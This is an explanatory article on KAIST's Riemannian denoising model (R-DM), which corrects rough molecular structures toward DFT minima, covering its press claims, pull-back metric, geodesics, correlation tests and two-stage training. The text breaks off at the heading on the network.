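# KAIST's Riemannian denoising model (R-DM) and its claim of chemical accuracy in molecular structure

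## What did KAIST announce, and what task does the model perform?

The Riemannian denoising model (R-DM) is an AI model that corrects the three-dimensional structures of molecules. It starts with a rough arrangement of a molecule's atoms and moves the atoms towards the arrangement that a much slower quantum-chemical calculation would give. The chemist Woo Youn Kim and three colleagues developed it at KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon, South Korea. *Nature Computational Science* published their paper on 2 January 2026, and KAIST (2026) announced the result to the press on 10 February.

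*Riemannian Denoising Model for Molecular Structure Optimization with Chemical Accuracy* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) credits the design of the method and the experiments to its joint first authors, Jeheon Woo and Seonghwan Kim. Jun Hyeong Kim, a doctoral student, ran the tests on generating molecular shapes, and Woo Youn Kim supervised. Jeheon Woo works at the supercomputing centre of KISTI, a national institute for scientific information and computing, while the other three are at KAIST. Woo Youn Kim's KAIST profile lists generative AI for molecular design, as well as a quantum-chemistry package and software for exploring reactions, and R-DM is related to both kinds of work.

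KAIST made these claims for the model:

- R-DM reached up to 20 times the accuracy of existing AI models.
- Its errors are so small that its predictions are almost indistinguishable from precise quantum-mechanical calculations. The paper's term is "chemical accuracy", by convention an energy error below 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol).
- Its performance is the highest in the world among AI methods for predicting molecular structure.
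- It takes the energy of a molecule into account directly, where earlier AI models only imitated molecular shapes. Woo Youn Kim called it "the first case where artificial intelligence has understood the basic principles of chemistry".
- It could speed up the development of drugs, battery materials and catalysts. It could also predict reaction paths quickly during chemical accidents or the spread of hazardous substances, when experiments are hard to do.

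The mention of chemical accidents makes more sense given that part of the funding came from a Korean government-backed programme on predicting and preventing them. The Korean press repeated most of the announcement unchanged. Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Revolutionizes Molecular Design with Physics-Learning AI* gave the first figure as "up to more than 20 times" and changed the world's highest level to a "world-class" one, which may only be a difference in translation.

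By then the method was more than a year old. Woo and colleagues posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv on 29 November 2024 and a revised one on 19 January 2026, after the journal had published the paper. A 2025 preprint on another server, Research Square, was titled *Riemannian Denoising Score Matching for Molecular Structure Optimization with Chemical Accuracy*. It used the name R-DSM for the model, after score matching, a technique for training such models. Its abstract included a claim of "state-of-the-art performance". The January 2026 abstract omits that phrase and claims an advantage over conventional denoising models, which measure distances in ordinary space. Three weeks after that revision, KAIST claimed the world's highest level.

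### Finding the bottom of a valley

A molecule's energy depends on the positions of its atoms, and chemists call this function the potential energy surface. The energy rises steeply when two bonded atoms are pulled apart or pressed together, but it usually changes much less when one half of the molecule turns about a single bond. A molecule of N atoms has 3N position coordinates, six of which normally describe only the whole molecule's location and orientation. That leaves three to describe the shape of water (two bond lengths and an angle) and 21 for ethanol, which has nine atoms. Nobody can draw a surface over 21 dimensions, but the usual picture of hills and valleys, which KAIST also used, still describes it well enough.

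Stable structures lie at the minima of this surface, where no net force acts on any atom and every small distortion raises the energy. A minimum's basin is the region from which going downhill leads to that minimum. Most sizeable molecules have several minima. Butane, for example, has a chain of four carbon atoms, and rotating one end about the middle bond takes the molecule through three minima: one with the chain stretched out and two, mirror images of each other, with the chain bent. Such stable shapes of the same molecule, with the same bonds, are called conformers. Butane's stretched conformer is more stable than the bent ones by somewhat less than 1 kcal/mol.

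R-DM does structure optimization, also called relaxation. It starts from one rough structure and moves the atoms until they reach a nearby energy minimum. This is a narrower task than finding all the conformers of a molecule, or the most stable one, which requires searching many minima. Woo and colleagues kept the distortions they used in training small enough for a structure to stay in its own basin, so the model should turn a rough version of bent butane into a better version of bent butane, even though the stretched form has lower energy. KAIST's comparison with looking for the lowest valley in a huge mountain range fits the search for conformers better than it fits what the model does.

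The conventional way to optimize a structure is a loop.

1. Compute the energy of the current structure and the force on each atom. The force is the downhill slope of the energy surface at that point.
2. Move the atoms a short way. Simple optimizers follow the forces; better ones also use the forces from earlier rounds to estimate how the surface curves.
3. Stop if the remaining forces are below a set tolerance. Otherwise go back to the first step.

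Researchers choose the tolerance. *Deep learning of dynamically responsive chemical Hamiltonians with semiempirical quantum mechanics*, for instance, describes optimizations of drug molecules with a tolerance of 0.0015 electronvolts per ångström on the slope. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

The first step takes nearly all the computing time. Density functional theory (DFT), the quantum-chemical method that supplied most of the reference energies for R-DM, calculates the energy from how the electrons are distributed around the atomic nuclei. That distribution depends on the electric field, which the electrons themselves partly produce. So the program guesses a distribution, computes the field, computes a new distribution from the field, and repeats until the old and new distributions match. Each pass is a self-consistent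 field (SCF) cycle, and the whole procedure starts again once the atoms have moved. Woo and colleagues tested 964 small molecules with at most nine atoms other than hydrogen, starting from reasonable structures. On average, the optimization took 9.1 rounds of the loop, about 95 SCF cycles and 1,200 seconds of SCF computing time. Twenty minutes is bearable for one small molecule but a serious obstacle when screening a hundred thousand candidates, and the computing time for standard DFT grows roughly with the cube of the molecule's size.

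A classical force field does not model electrons. It uses fixed formulas that treat bonds and angles roughly as springs, with added terms for twisting about bonds and for attraction, repulsion and electric charge between atoms further apart. The relevant one here is MMFF, the Merck molecular force field. It contains no AI, and one evaluation takes a tiny fraction of the time of a DFT calculation, but its minima lie in slightly different places from those of DFT.

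An optimizer finds a minimum of the surface it is given, even if that surface is wrong. In *Deep learning of dynamically responsive chemical Hamiltonians*, about 40% of 837 molecules ended up in unphysical structures when the forces came from a purely neural model. When the researchers combined the neural network with a simplified quantum-mechanical calculation, none did. The optimization loop is easy to run quickly, but it is hard to get forces that are both accurate and quick to compute.

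To compare the end result with a reference structure, chemists usually give the root mean square deviation, or RMSD, of the atomic positions. A program first lays one structure over the other as closely as it can, and then computes

RMSD = √[ (1/N) · Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|² ],

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the positions of atom i in the two structures. If one atom out of ten is 0.3 Å out of place and the others are exact, the RMSD is about 0.09 Å. It is also 0.09 Å if all ten are off by 0.09 Å each, and the formula takes no account of whether the error stretches a stiff bond or turns a loose end of the molecule. For the MMFF structures that served as starting points in the main test of R-DM, Woo and colleagues report a median RMSD of 0.137 Å from the DFT structures. "Rough", then, means errors of around a tenth of a bond length. The molecule is perfectly recognizable.

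### Removing noise instead of following forces

R-DM replaces the loop of force calculations with a method that first became popular for generating images. appliedAI's *GeoDiff*, an introduction to an earlier molecular model of this family, traces the idea to thermodynamics, where heated particles spread out into disorder. A denoising model is a neural network trained for the harder task of restoring order.

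Training requires a collection of molecular structures known to be stable. A program adds noise to one of them by moving its atoms random amounts, then passes the result to the network, which proposes a correction for each atom. The program compares the proposal with the correction that would restore the original structure and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After many repetitions with many molecules and different amounts of noise, the network gives useful corrections for structures that were not in the collection.

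Structure optimization starts from a real but inaccurate molecule, whereas image generators start from pure noise and produce a new picture. In *Molecular relaxation by reverse diffusion with time step prediction*, Kahouli, Hessmann and colleagues (2024) introduced a model called MoreRed, which explicitly treats any distorted structure as a noisy copy of the corresponding stable one, so that relaxing a molecule means removing noise from it. They also saw a practical advantage in the training data. A neural network that predicts forces needs a lot of quantum-chemical data on both distorted and stable structures. A denoising model needs only the stable structures, because the program generates the distorted ones itself with very little computation.

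Force-field errors, however, are systematic. MMFF may, for example, get a certain kind of angle wrong in the same direction every time. Training on random noise can prepare a network for such errors only if the noisy structures resemble the force-field structures closely enough. Woo and colleagues therefore adjusted the amount of noise until the noisy structures were about as far from the DFT structures as the MMFF structures are. They offer no proof that this suffices and describe their solution as empirical.

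The network's corrections act much like forces, since they point from the current structure towards a stable one, but they are not forces, and R-DM computes no energy while it corrects a molecule. Its only links to energy are the training structures, which already lie at energy minima, and the way it measures the distance between two structures.

### Diffusion, flow matching and a confusion of names

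A trained denoising network can be put to work in more than one way. Leaving out the geometry that is particular to R-DM, and writing f(x) for the correction that the network gives at structure x, a step of a diffusion sampler has the form

x ← x + a · f(x) + b · z,

where z is fresh random noise and the numbers a and b change over the run according to a schedule. Each step moves the atoms towards the stable structure and then jostles them a little, so two runs from the same starting structure can end in slightly different places. The randomness is useful to anyone who wants a variety of results. Flow matching has no random term:

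x ← x + c · f(x).

Here the atoms follow a fixed path from the noisy structure to the clean one, so the same starting structure always gives the same result. That suits structure optimization, where each rough structure should have one answer.

Woo and colleagues built R-DM so that a single trained network works with both diffusion and flow-matching steps, and they used flow matching for all their main results because its errors were slightly lower. The two kinds of step also explain the confusion in the press over the model's name. The paper and the text of KAIST's announcement use "Riemannian denoising model", but a picture caption in the same announcement uses "Riemannian Diffusion Model", and Asia Business Daily printed "Riemann Diffusion Model" throughout. The abbreviation R-DM fits either name. "Diffusion" correctly describes where the method comes from and one way to run it, while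 "denoising" covers both ways.

### What goes in and what comes out

R-DM needs the element and position of every atom in a rough structure, which atoms are bonded, and a few properties of each atom, such as its formal charge. It returns new positions for the same atoms but no energy, so Woo and colleagues had to run a separate DFT calculation to assess how good a corrected structure was.

The model is only slightly less accurate without the list of bonds. Woo and colleagues trained a second version of the network on only the elements and positions, and started both versions from MMFF structures. The median RMSD was 0.032 Å with the bonds and 0.034 Å without them. All the main results come from the version with bonds. Requiring the bonds is hardly a restriction for ordinary organic molecules, since a chemist who wants a structure normally knows them already.

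R-DM needs a three-dimensional molecular structure as input; a chemical formula is not enough. GeoDiff, by comparison, starts from a flat diagram of atoms and bonds and generates a set of three-dimensional conformers. R-DM also cannot add an atom or swap one element for another, so it does not invent molecules. Other programs do propose new drugs or battery materials, and the phrase "molecular design" in KAIST's announcement could suggest that R-DM is one of them.

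In practice, another program would supply the starting structure. A standard tool such as ETKDG, part of the free chemistry software RDKit, turns a chemist's drawing of a candidate molecule into a plausible three-dimensional shape within moments, and MMFF can relax that shape to the nearest minimum of its own energy surface. R-DM then moves the atoms towards the positions DFT would give them. The chemist can use the resulting structure as it is, or pass it to DFT for a final optimization that starts closer to the DFT minimum.

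R-DM differs from an ordinary denoising model in the kind of noise it removes. The simplest noise shifts every atom by a random amount along each of the three axes, regardless of how the atoms are bonded. But a displacement of a tenth of an ångström along a stiff bond raises the molecule's energy far more than the same displacement in a direction that only turns part of the molecule. When Woo and colleagues generated structures with this simple noise, it often broke bonds or formed new ones. Much of a network's training on such structures goes to repairing damage that no sensible starting structure would contain. To avoid this, Woo and colleagues measured distance by a rule that changes with the positions of the atoms, and the word "Riemannian" refers to this rule.

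## How can the distance between two structures be made to follow energy?

Ethane is small enough to show the problem with a few lines of arithmetic. It consists of two methyl groups, each a carbon atom with three hydrogens attached, joined by a single bond between the carbons.

### Stretching a bond and turning a methyl group

Sliding one methyl group 0.1 Å straight away from the other stretches the carbon-carbon bond by the same amount. For small changes, a bond behaves like a spring with energy ½kx², where x is the stretch and k is the stiffness. A typical textbook value of k for this bond is a little over 600 kcal/mol per square ångström, so the stretch raises the energy by about 3 kcal/mol.

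Now leave the bond alone and turn the methyl group about it until each of its hydrogens has again moved 0.1 Å, which takes a turn of about 5.6°. The energy of turning goes up and down three times in a full circle, roughly as

E = (V/2) · (1 − cos 3φ),

where φ is the angle from the stable position and V is the height of the barrier, about 2.9 kcal/mol in ethane. At 5.6° this comes to about 0.06 kcal/mol.

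The stretch raises the energy about fifty times as much as the turn, and no reasonable choice of textbook values would eliminate that difference. Yet the RMSDs from undistorted ethane, after alignment, are 0.050 Å for the stretch and 0.043 Å for the turn. By RMSD, the two errors are almost equally bad, although the energy of the stretch is three times the limit for chemical accuracy and that of the turn is negligible. Turning alone raises the energy by 2.9 kcal/mol only when the methyl group has rotated 60° to the top of the barrier, where its hydrogens are a full ångström from where they started.

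A network trained to reduce ordinary distance therefore lowers its loss about as much by correcting the turn, which barely changes the energy, as by correcting the stretch, which raises it sharply.

### The q-coordinates

Woo and colleagues start from the distances between atoms instead of their positions. For each pair of atoms they divide the distance by the sum of the two covalent radii. An atom's covalent radius is roughly its share of the length of a single bond, so the ratio r is close to 1 for two atoms with a single bond between them. They then convert r into a new coordinate:

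q = exp[−1.7(r − 1)] + 0.01/r.

A close pair has a large q and a distant pair has a q near zero. For measuring changes, the slope matters more than the value. Its size is

|dq/dr| = 1.7 · exp[−1.7(r − 1)] + 0.01/r²,

and it falls quickly as the atoms move apart. For two carbon atoms, with a covalent radius of 0.76 Å each, the numbers are:

| r | Distance between the carbons | Size of the slope | Change in q if the distance changes by 0.1 Å |
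|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 Å | 1.71 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 3.0 Å | 0.31 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 4.6 Å | 0.058 | 0.0038 |

The same 0.1 Å counts about thirty times as much between bonded carbons as between carbons three bond lengths apart.

The exponential comes from the Morse potential, a standard formula for the energy of two atoms at a distance d:

V(d) = D · (1 − exp[−a(d − d₀)])² − D.

Here d₀ is the distance with the lowest energy, D is the depth of the well and a sets its width. The curve rises steeply as the atoms press together and levels off as they separate. The term 0.01/r contributes almost nothing at bonding distances, but it decays more slowly than the exponential and accounts for most of the remaining slope beyond about r = 6. It also becomes infinite at zero distance, so no path of finite length can put two atoms in the same place.

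The formula uses no quantum chemistry. It has no counterpart to the well depth D, and it distinguishes elements only by their radii. A triple bond between two carbons gets the same formula as a single bond. The formula still captures some of the difference in stiffness because triple bonds are shorter, with r at about 0.8, where the slope is about 2.4. Woo and colleagues took the constants 1.7 and 0.01 from earlier work on chemical reactions rather than tuning them to the molecules used to test R-DM.

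### From coordinates to a metric

A molecule of N atoms has N(N − 1)/2 pairs of atoms. Ethane, with eight atoms, has 28 pairs but only 18 independent ways of changing its shape. *Initial estimate for minimum energy pathways and transition states* (2020) points out that the pairs outnumber even the 3N position coordinates in molecules with more than seven atoms. Most lists of 28 distances therefore match no arrangement of eight atoms, just as no triangle has sides of 1, 1 and 3. The lists that do match one form a curved 18-dimensional surface inside a 28-dimensional space.

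R-DM is named for its Riemannian metric, a rule for length that depends on position. A hiker uses a similar rule when measuring a route in hours instead of kilometres, since a kilometre up a cliff takes longer than a kilometre along a path. To get such a rule for molecules, Woo and colleagues take a tiny displacement dx of the atoms, calculate how much every q changes, and use the ordinary length of that list of changes as the length of the displacement.

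In symbols, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the q-coordinates with respect to the atomic positions. It has one row for each pair of atoms and one column for each position coordinate, so for ethane it is a 28 × 24 matrix. The changes in q are dq = J dx, and the length ds of the displacement follows from

ds² = |dq|² = dxᵀ JᵀJ dx.

The matrix g = JᵀJ is the metric. Mathematicians call it a pull-back metric because it carries the ordinary rule for length in the q-coordinates back to the atomic positions. It changes from structure to structure because the slopes in J do. Moving or rotating the whole molecule has zero length because no distance between atoms changes, and Woo and colleagues leave those six directions out of their calculations.

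The length of a longer path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and a geodesic is a path that is locally the shortest. Every point on it has to be a possible molecule, so it usually cannot run straight through the space of q-coordinates, much as a ship cannot take the tunnel that would be the shortest connection between two ports. To find the geodesic distance between two structures, a program places a chain of intermediate structures between them, shifts these until the chain is as short as possible, and adds up the pieces:

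L = Σ ‖q⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ − q⁽ⁿ⁾‖,

where q⁽ⁿ⁾ is the list of q-coordinates of the n-th structure in the chain.

With a covalent radius of 0.31 Å for hydrogen, the stretch of ethane has a length of about 0.12 in these units and the turn about 0.0013. The turn is so short because it changes only the distances between hydrogens at opposite ends of the molecule, and for those r is 4 or more. The metric puts the two distortions in the right order, and their lengths differ by a factor of about 90, although their RMSDs were nearly equal.

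### Borrowed from reaction paths

The recipe comes from the study of chemical reactions, where chemists want to know the path that atoms take from the starting molecule to the product, and their programs need a first guess at it. The obvious guess is to move every atom in a straight line, but this often pushes atoms into each other (Hait, Estrada Pabón and colleagues, 2025, *Locating Ab Initio Transition States via Approximate Geodesics*). An older remedy, linear synchronous transit, interpolates the distances between atoms instead and then looks for the positions that best fit those distances. The fit is inexact when no arrangement of the atoms has all the interpolated distances.

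Xiaolei Zhu, Keiran Thompson and Todd Martínez published a way around this in 2019, called geodesic interpolation. Their program considers only possible structures and searches among them for the shortest path under the pull-back metric. *Atomistic Descriptor Optimization Using Complementary Euclidean and Geodesic Distance Information* (Iyer and Rubenstein, 2024) explains that a straight line in some set of coordinates is likely to follow a low-energy route only if the energy surface is almost flat in those coordinates. Zhu and colleagues found that methods using inverse distances had worked comparatively well because they came closer to this condition, and they chose the q-coordinates to come closer still. The approach was quick enough for biomolecular systems of about a thousand atoms. Others have since used it for purposes other than studying reactions. In *WS22 database, Wigner Sampling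 and geometry interpolation for configurationally diverse molecular datasets*, researchers joined each molecule's stable conformers by geodesics of 20 segments to collect structures between them.

The link between geodesics and energy is older. Kenichi Fukui is known for describing a reaction by the path of steepest descent from the top of the energy barrier, and in 1979 he and Akitomo Tachibana gave this path a geometrical meaning. Under a suitable metric, the path of steepest descent is a geodesic. The metric is built from the gradient of the energy, ∇E, which lists how fast the energy changes with each position coordinate:

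g = (∇E)(∇E)ᵀ.

Put into the formula for length, this gives

ds² = dxᵀ (∇E)(∇E)ᵀ dx = (∇E · dx)², so ds = |∇E · dx| = |dE|.

The length of each small step is the energy gained or lost in it. If the energy only falls, from 5 kcal/mol to zero, the path has length 5, whatever route the atoms take. If a path climbs from zero over a barrier of 12 and comes down to 4, its length is 12 + 8 = 20. As Hait and colleagues explain, no path can be shorter than the difference in energy between its two ends, and a path on which the energy only falls, or only rises, is exactly that long. Such a path normally exists between two structures in the same basin, so the distance between them equals their difference in energy.

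### How close is the approximation?

Woo and colleagues argue that if JᵀJ approximates this gradient metric, the geodesic distance between two structures in the same basin becomes proportional to their energy difference. But the approximation cannot hold everywhere, and it is worst at the minimum, where the structures are supposed to end up.

At an energy minimum the gradient is zero, so the gradient metric assigns zero length to every tiny displacement, even one along a stiff bond, while JᵀJ does not vanish. Away from the minimum, the gradient metric still assigns no length to movements that keep the energy constant. JᵀJ assigns some length to almost any change of shape, though a twist that starts at exactly 0° or 180° can be an exception. The gradient metric has rank 1, while JᵀJ for ethane has rank 18.

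Hait, Martínez and colleagues used the gradient metric itself, with energies from a machine-learned force field. They generated an initial path by geodesic interpolation, then shortened it under the gradient metric. Because |dE| has a kink wherever the path changes from uphill to downhill, they had to add a small constant to keep the optimization stable. For reactions, the search for the true top of the barrier took on average 30% fewer steps when it started from the highest point of these paths than when it started from the guesses of an established method that uses quantum chemistry throughout. Using the same approach in R-DM would reintroduce the forces that the denoising method was meant to avoid.

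One can also build a metric from the second derivatives of the energy, which describe how sharply the energy surface curves. *A Riemannian Framework for Chemical Reaction Dynamics* (Mundim, 2026) does this to study how water breaks apart. For a spring with energy ½kx², such a metric gives a displacement x the length L = √k · x, so the energy is L²/2. The metric does not vanish at a minimum, but near the top of a barrier the surface curves downwards in one direction, which makes the squared length in that direction negative.

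Inside a basin, JᵀJ is more like this metric than like Fukui's. Doubling a small stretch from the minimum roughly doubles the geodesic distance and quadruples the energy difference. Near a minimum, the energy difference should therefore grow with the square of the geodesic distance rather than in direct proportion to it.

For R-DM, it is enough that structures with the same energy lie at about the same distance from the minimum; the distance need not be proportional to the energy. Woo and colleagues illustrate this with energy contours. In ordinary space, the contours around a minimum are stretched because some directions are stiff and others soft, so the steepest way down often points well to the side of the minimum. In their drawing for the new metric, the contours are nearly concentric circles, and the steepest way down points straight at the centre. A correction back along the geodesic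 then has nearly the same direction as the force.

How round the contours are depends on the molecule and the kind of movement. In ethane, circular contours would require the stretch to be about seven times as long as the turn, because energy grows with the square of distance and √50 is about 7. The actual factor is 90, so the metric overcorrects and assigns almost no distance to turning a methyl group. This does little harm to the energy, because such a turn contributes little to it, but the metric also gives little weight to getting the turn right. Ethane is an extreme case, since only hydrogens change their distances when it turns. In a larger molecule, a turn usually moves heavier atoms past each other, with smaller values of r and so more weight.

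### The correlation test

The case for the metric therefore rests on measurements. Woo and colleagues picked 1,000 small molecules at random and took two structures of each, one relaxed with MMFF and one with DFT. They calculated the energy of both with DFT, without letting the atoms move, and compared the energy difference with three measures of how far apart the structures were. One was the RMSD. Another was the mean distance error, the average change over all the distances between atoms, in which a bonded pair counts no more than a pair at opposite ends of the molecule. The last was the geodesic distance. The supplement to *Riemannian Denoising Score Matching for Molecular Structure Optimization with Chemical Accuracy* gives the correlation coefficients for all three:

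| Measure of structural difference | Correlation with energy difference | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|
| RMSD | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Mean distance error | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Geodesic distance | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The first version of the paper gave 0.88 for the geodesic distance, a difference too small to matter.

The low value for RMSD is expected from the ethane example, since Woo and colleagues found that MMFF and DFT structures differ mainly in bond angles and in the twists about bonds. Using distances instead of positions helps somewhat, but the geodesic distance helps more because it gives close pairs of atoms more weight.

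What kind of relation a correlation of 0.90 supports depends on the scale. Both axes of the published plots are logarithmic, and the coefficients printed on them most naturally refer to the logarithms. On such axes any power law,

|ΔE| = c · Lᵖ, or log |ΔE| = log c + p · log L,

appears as a straight line with slope p. Perfect proportionality (p = 1) and a perfect square law (p = 2) would both give a correlation of exactly 1. Only the slope could tell them apart, and Woo and colleagues do not report it. Their result is good evidence that energy rises with geodesic distance in a fairly regular way, which is what the picture of concentric circles calls for. It does not show that the two are proportional.

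The correlation of 0.90 also leaves a good deal of scatter. After a straight-line fit, about 44% of the original spread in the logarithm of the energy difference remains. MMFF errors range from trivial to tens of kcal/mol, so two molecules with the same geodesic distance can still have quite different energy errors. The test covers only the differences between MMFF and DFT in molecules with at most nine atoms other than hydrogen. This choice is sensible because R-DM has to correct those errors in its main test, but a high correlation for these modest errors doesn't guarantee one for badly distorted structures.

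Iyer and Rubenstein were more cautious about geodesic distance in a separate study of ethanol, malonaldehyde and aspirin. They wanted better numerical descriptions of molecules for machine-learned force fields, and asked how much could be learned about geodesic distance from ordinary distance, and vice versa. They found that the two were not interchangeable. They write that geodesic distance is not always better or more informative, and they then designed descriptions that capture both.

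### Energy along the two kinds of path

Woo and colleagues also calculated the energy at points along three paths from the MMFF structure to the DFT structure, for three molecules in the main paper and a dozen in the supplement. In the first, each atom moves in a straight line, as it would under an ideal denoising network trained with ordinary distances. The second is the geodesic, which an ideal network would follow if trained with the new metric, including noise drawn according to it. The third is the path that an ordinary energy minimization takes.

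Along the straight lines, the energy first rose sharply, sometimes far above that of the MMFF structure, and then fell to the DFT value. Along the geodesics, it fell smoothly, much as it did in the energy minimization. The two kinds of path were similar in length, measured by the accumulated RMSD between neighbouring points, so the geodesics did not avoid the rise in energy by taking a long detour.

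A methyl group shows how such a hump can arise. Suppose the group in the rough structure is turned 40° from its stable position, which raises the energy by about 2.2 kcal/mol if the barrier is as high as in ethane. As the group turns back, each hydrogen should follow an arc around the bond axis. A straight line cuts across that arc, and at its midpoint the hydrogen is about 0.06 Å too close to its carbon. The remaining 20° turn accounts for only about 0.7 kcal/mol there, but squeezing three stiff carbon-hydrogen bonds adds more than 3, so the energy climbs to about 4 kcal/mol before dropping to zero. Under the pull-back metric, that squeeze would make the path much longer, so the geodesic keeps the hydrogens close to the arc.

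## How is the model trained, and how does it correct a structure?

In use, R-DM is given only the rough structure, not the DFT structure at the other end of the geodesic, so the network has to learn to predict the geodesic's initial direction. Woo and colleagues train it by moving known DFT structures along random geodesics and having the network predict the direction back.

The DFT structures for the main test come from QM9, a public collection of about 133,000 small organic molecules. Each has at most nine atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or fluorine, plus hydrogens. Woo and colleagues randomly chose 100,000 molecules for training and 10,000 for testing.

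### Drawing the noise

A ship on a globe can move only along the surface, so its possible velocities at any point lie in a flat plane that touches the globe there, called the tangent space. A molecule also has a tangent space, and each vector in it gives every atom a velocity. Woo and colleagues draw a random vector from this space using Gaussian noise that is equally strong in all directions when measured by the new metric, not in ångströms.

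One way to write such a draw is to split the metric g = JᵀJ into its principal directions. Each direction uₖ is a pattern of atomic movements, and λₖ is the squared length that the metric assigns to it. The random vector is then

v = σ · Σ (zₖ / √λₖ) · uₖ,

where σ sets the overall amount of noise and the zₖ are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. A stiff pattern, such as the stretching of a bond, has a large λ and therefore gets only a small movement in ångströms, while a soft pattern gets a large one. By the ethane figures, a small step of fixed length carries the hydrogens of a turning methyl group about 90 times as far as it would stretch the carbon-carbon bond.

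The sum has to skip the six patterns that only shift or rotate the whole molecule, because their λ is zero and the formula would divide by zero. For the same reason, g has no strict inverse. The inverses in Woo and colleagues' formulas work only if read as pseudoinverses, which invert g for changes of shape and return zero for shifts and rotations. As a result, the noise does not move the molecule as a rigid body.

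In *Quotient-Space Diffusion Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) projected rigid movements out of ordinary diffusion models, so that the networks no longer had to predict them. The resulting models generated better structures, for both small molecules and proteins, than models without the projection.

Simply adding v to the atomic positions would move every atom in a straight line, and straight lines can squeeze bonds, as the methyl group showed. Woo and colleagues instead treat v as a starting velocity. The structure sets off with this velocity and follows the geodesic for one unit of time. This operation is the exponential map, written exp_x(v), and the distance covered equals the length of v under the metric. For a pull-back metric, the equation of the geodesic can take the form

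ẍ = −J⁺ J̇ ẋ,

where a dot means the rate of change along the path and J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. In the space of q-coordinates, such a path bends only as much as it must to stay among possible structures. Woo and colleagues solve the geodesic equation numerically with the Runge-Kutta method, which builds the path from short pieces.

A molecule of two atoms has only one distance, so its geodesic just changes q at constant speed. Let the atoms start at r = 1, where q = 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, and let the random draw be a step of length 0.1:

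- If the step lowers q to 0.91, the atoms move apart to r ≈ 1.062.
- If it raises q to 1.11, they move together to r ≈ 0.944.

For two carbon atoms 1.52 Å apart, this means a stretch of 0.094 Å or a compression of 0.085 Å. Compressing the pair by a given amount therefore covers more distance in the metric than stretching it by the same amount. Similarly, compressing a real bond takes more energy than stretching it equally, since the Morse curve is steeper on the inside of its well.

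### Comparing the noise with force-field errors

As a rough calculation, if ordinary Euclidean noise moves each atom in a molecule by about 0.1 Å along each axis, the RMSD is roughly 0.17 Å and the length of a typical bond changes by about 0.14 Å. At the stiffness of a carbon-carbon bond, that change raises the energy by 6 kcal/mol. In a molecule with 18 bonds, the total is more than 100 kcal/mol, enough to break a carbon-carbon bond.

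Woo and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise by generating 1,000 structures with each, at RMSDs similar to those of MMFF structures, and calculating their energies with DFT. The Euclidean structures often had broken or newly formed bonds, and their energies were much higher. The DFT calculation failed to converge for 23 of the Euclidean structures. Woo and colleagues left these out of the energy comparison, which probably makes the Euclidean noise look slightly better than it was.

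Structures distorted with Riemannian noise had energies close to those of the MMFF structures, and the noise, like MMFF's errors, mainly affected bond angles and twists. On the test molecules, the mean RMSD was 0.201 Å for the noise and 0.200 Å for MMFF, and the mean straight-line distance in q-coordinates was 0.131 for both. But the median RMSD was 0.185 Å for the noise and 0.137 Å for MMFF, so most MMFF structures are closer to the target than the typical training example, and a minority are much further away.

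### The loss

The training target for each noisy structure x is the tangent vector that leads back to the clean structure x₀. This vector is written exp⁻¹ₓ(x₀), where exp⁻¹ₓ is the inverse of the exponential map at x. It is the starting velocity that takes x to x₀ in one unit of time. In ordinary space, it would be the difference x₀ − x.

Training adjusts the network to minimize

L(θ) = E [ ∫ (1/σₜ²) · ‖ f_θ(xₜ) − exp⁻¹ₓₜ(x₀) ‖²_g dt ], with t running from 0 to t_max.

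The symbols mean the following:

- x₀ is the clean DFT structure and xₜ a noisy version of it.
- t is a position on the noise schedule, and σₜ is the amount of noise at that position. The noise grows with t, up to the limit t_max.
- f_θ(xₜ) is the network's output for the noisy structure, and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network.
- ‖·‖_g is length under the metric, so ‖v‖²_g = vᵀgv. The program therefore measures a mistake in the correction by how much it would change the q-coordinates.
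- E is the average over molecules and random draws.

The factor 1/σₜ² keeps the noisiest examples from dominating the loss. Doubling the noise doubles the length of the correction and roughly quadruples the squared error, and the factor cancels this growth. Replacing ‖·‖_g with ordinary length and the inverse exponential map with x₀ − xₜ gives the loss for E-DM, the comparison model that Woo and colleagues trained with the same kind of network but Euclidean noise and distances.

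Strictly, a diffusion model should learn the score, the direction in which the probability density of the noisy structures rises fastest. On a curved space, the score generally has no usable formula. Woo and colleagues use a result by the mathematician S. R. S. Varadhan, which approximates the score as exp⁻¹ₓₜ(x₀)/σₜ² for small amounts of noise. The target in the loss is therefore an approximation that is good only while the noise stays small.

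### Two stages of training

Riemannian noise takes a lot of computation because each noisy structure requires solving the geodesic equation. Woo and colleagues therefore start with ordinary Euclidean noise, which a program can generate instantly. But they then need the tangent vector for a pair of structures without knowing the geodesic that connects them, and finding the geodesic for every pair would also take too much computation.

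Woo and colleagues approximate the geodesic, the shortest path from the noisy structure to the clean one along the surface of possible structures. They start with the straight line between the two in the space of q-coordinates, which is easy to compute but leaves the surface immediately. They project this line onto the tangent space to get a direction that the atoms can follow. Projection shortens the vector, so they stretch it back to the length of the straight line. The true geodesic is never shorter than the straight line, so the approximate target is, if anything, slightly too short, but the error is small for small distortions.

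The second stage uses Riemannian noise. Woo and colleagues generated and stored three noisy versions of each QM9 structure in advance. The geodesic for each version is known, so reversing the velocity at its far end gives the exact vector that leads back to the original structure. The network sees the same noisy structures repeatedly instead of fresh ones, which reduces variety. Even so, accuracy on QM9 improved substantially with the second stage.

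Both stages use only the beginning of the noise schedule, which ends at 1. The limit t_max is 0.3 for Euclidean noise and 0.03 for Riemannian noise. These limits are positions on the schedule, and σ is measured in ångströms for Euclidean noise but in the units of q for Riemannian noise, so the tenfold smaller limit does not mean a tenth of the distortion.

The table of settings in the supplement to *Riemannian Denoising Score Matching for Molecular Structure Optimization with Chemical Accuracy* lists 1,500 of the schedule's 5,000 steps for the Riemannian model but all 5,000 for the Euclidean one (E-DM). If the final E-DM kept this setting, it spent a good part of its training on structures far more distorted than any MMFF produces, which would put it at a disadvantage in the comparison for a reason unrelated to the choice of metric.

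### The network

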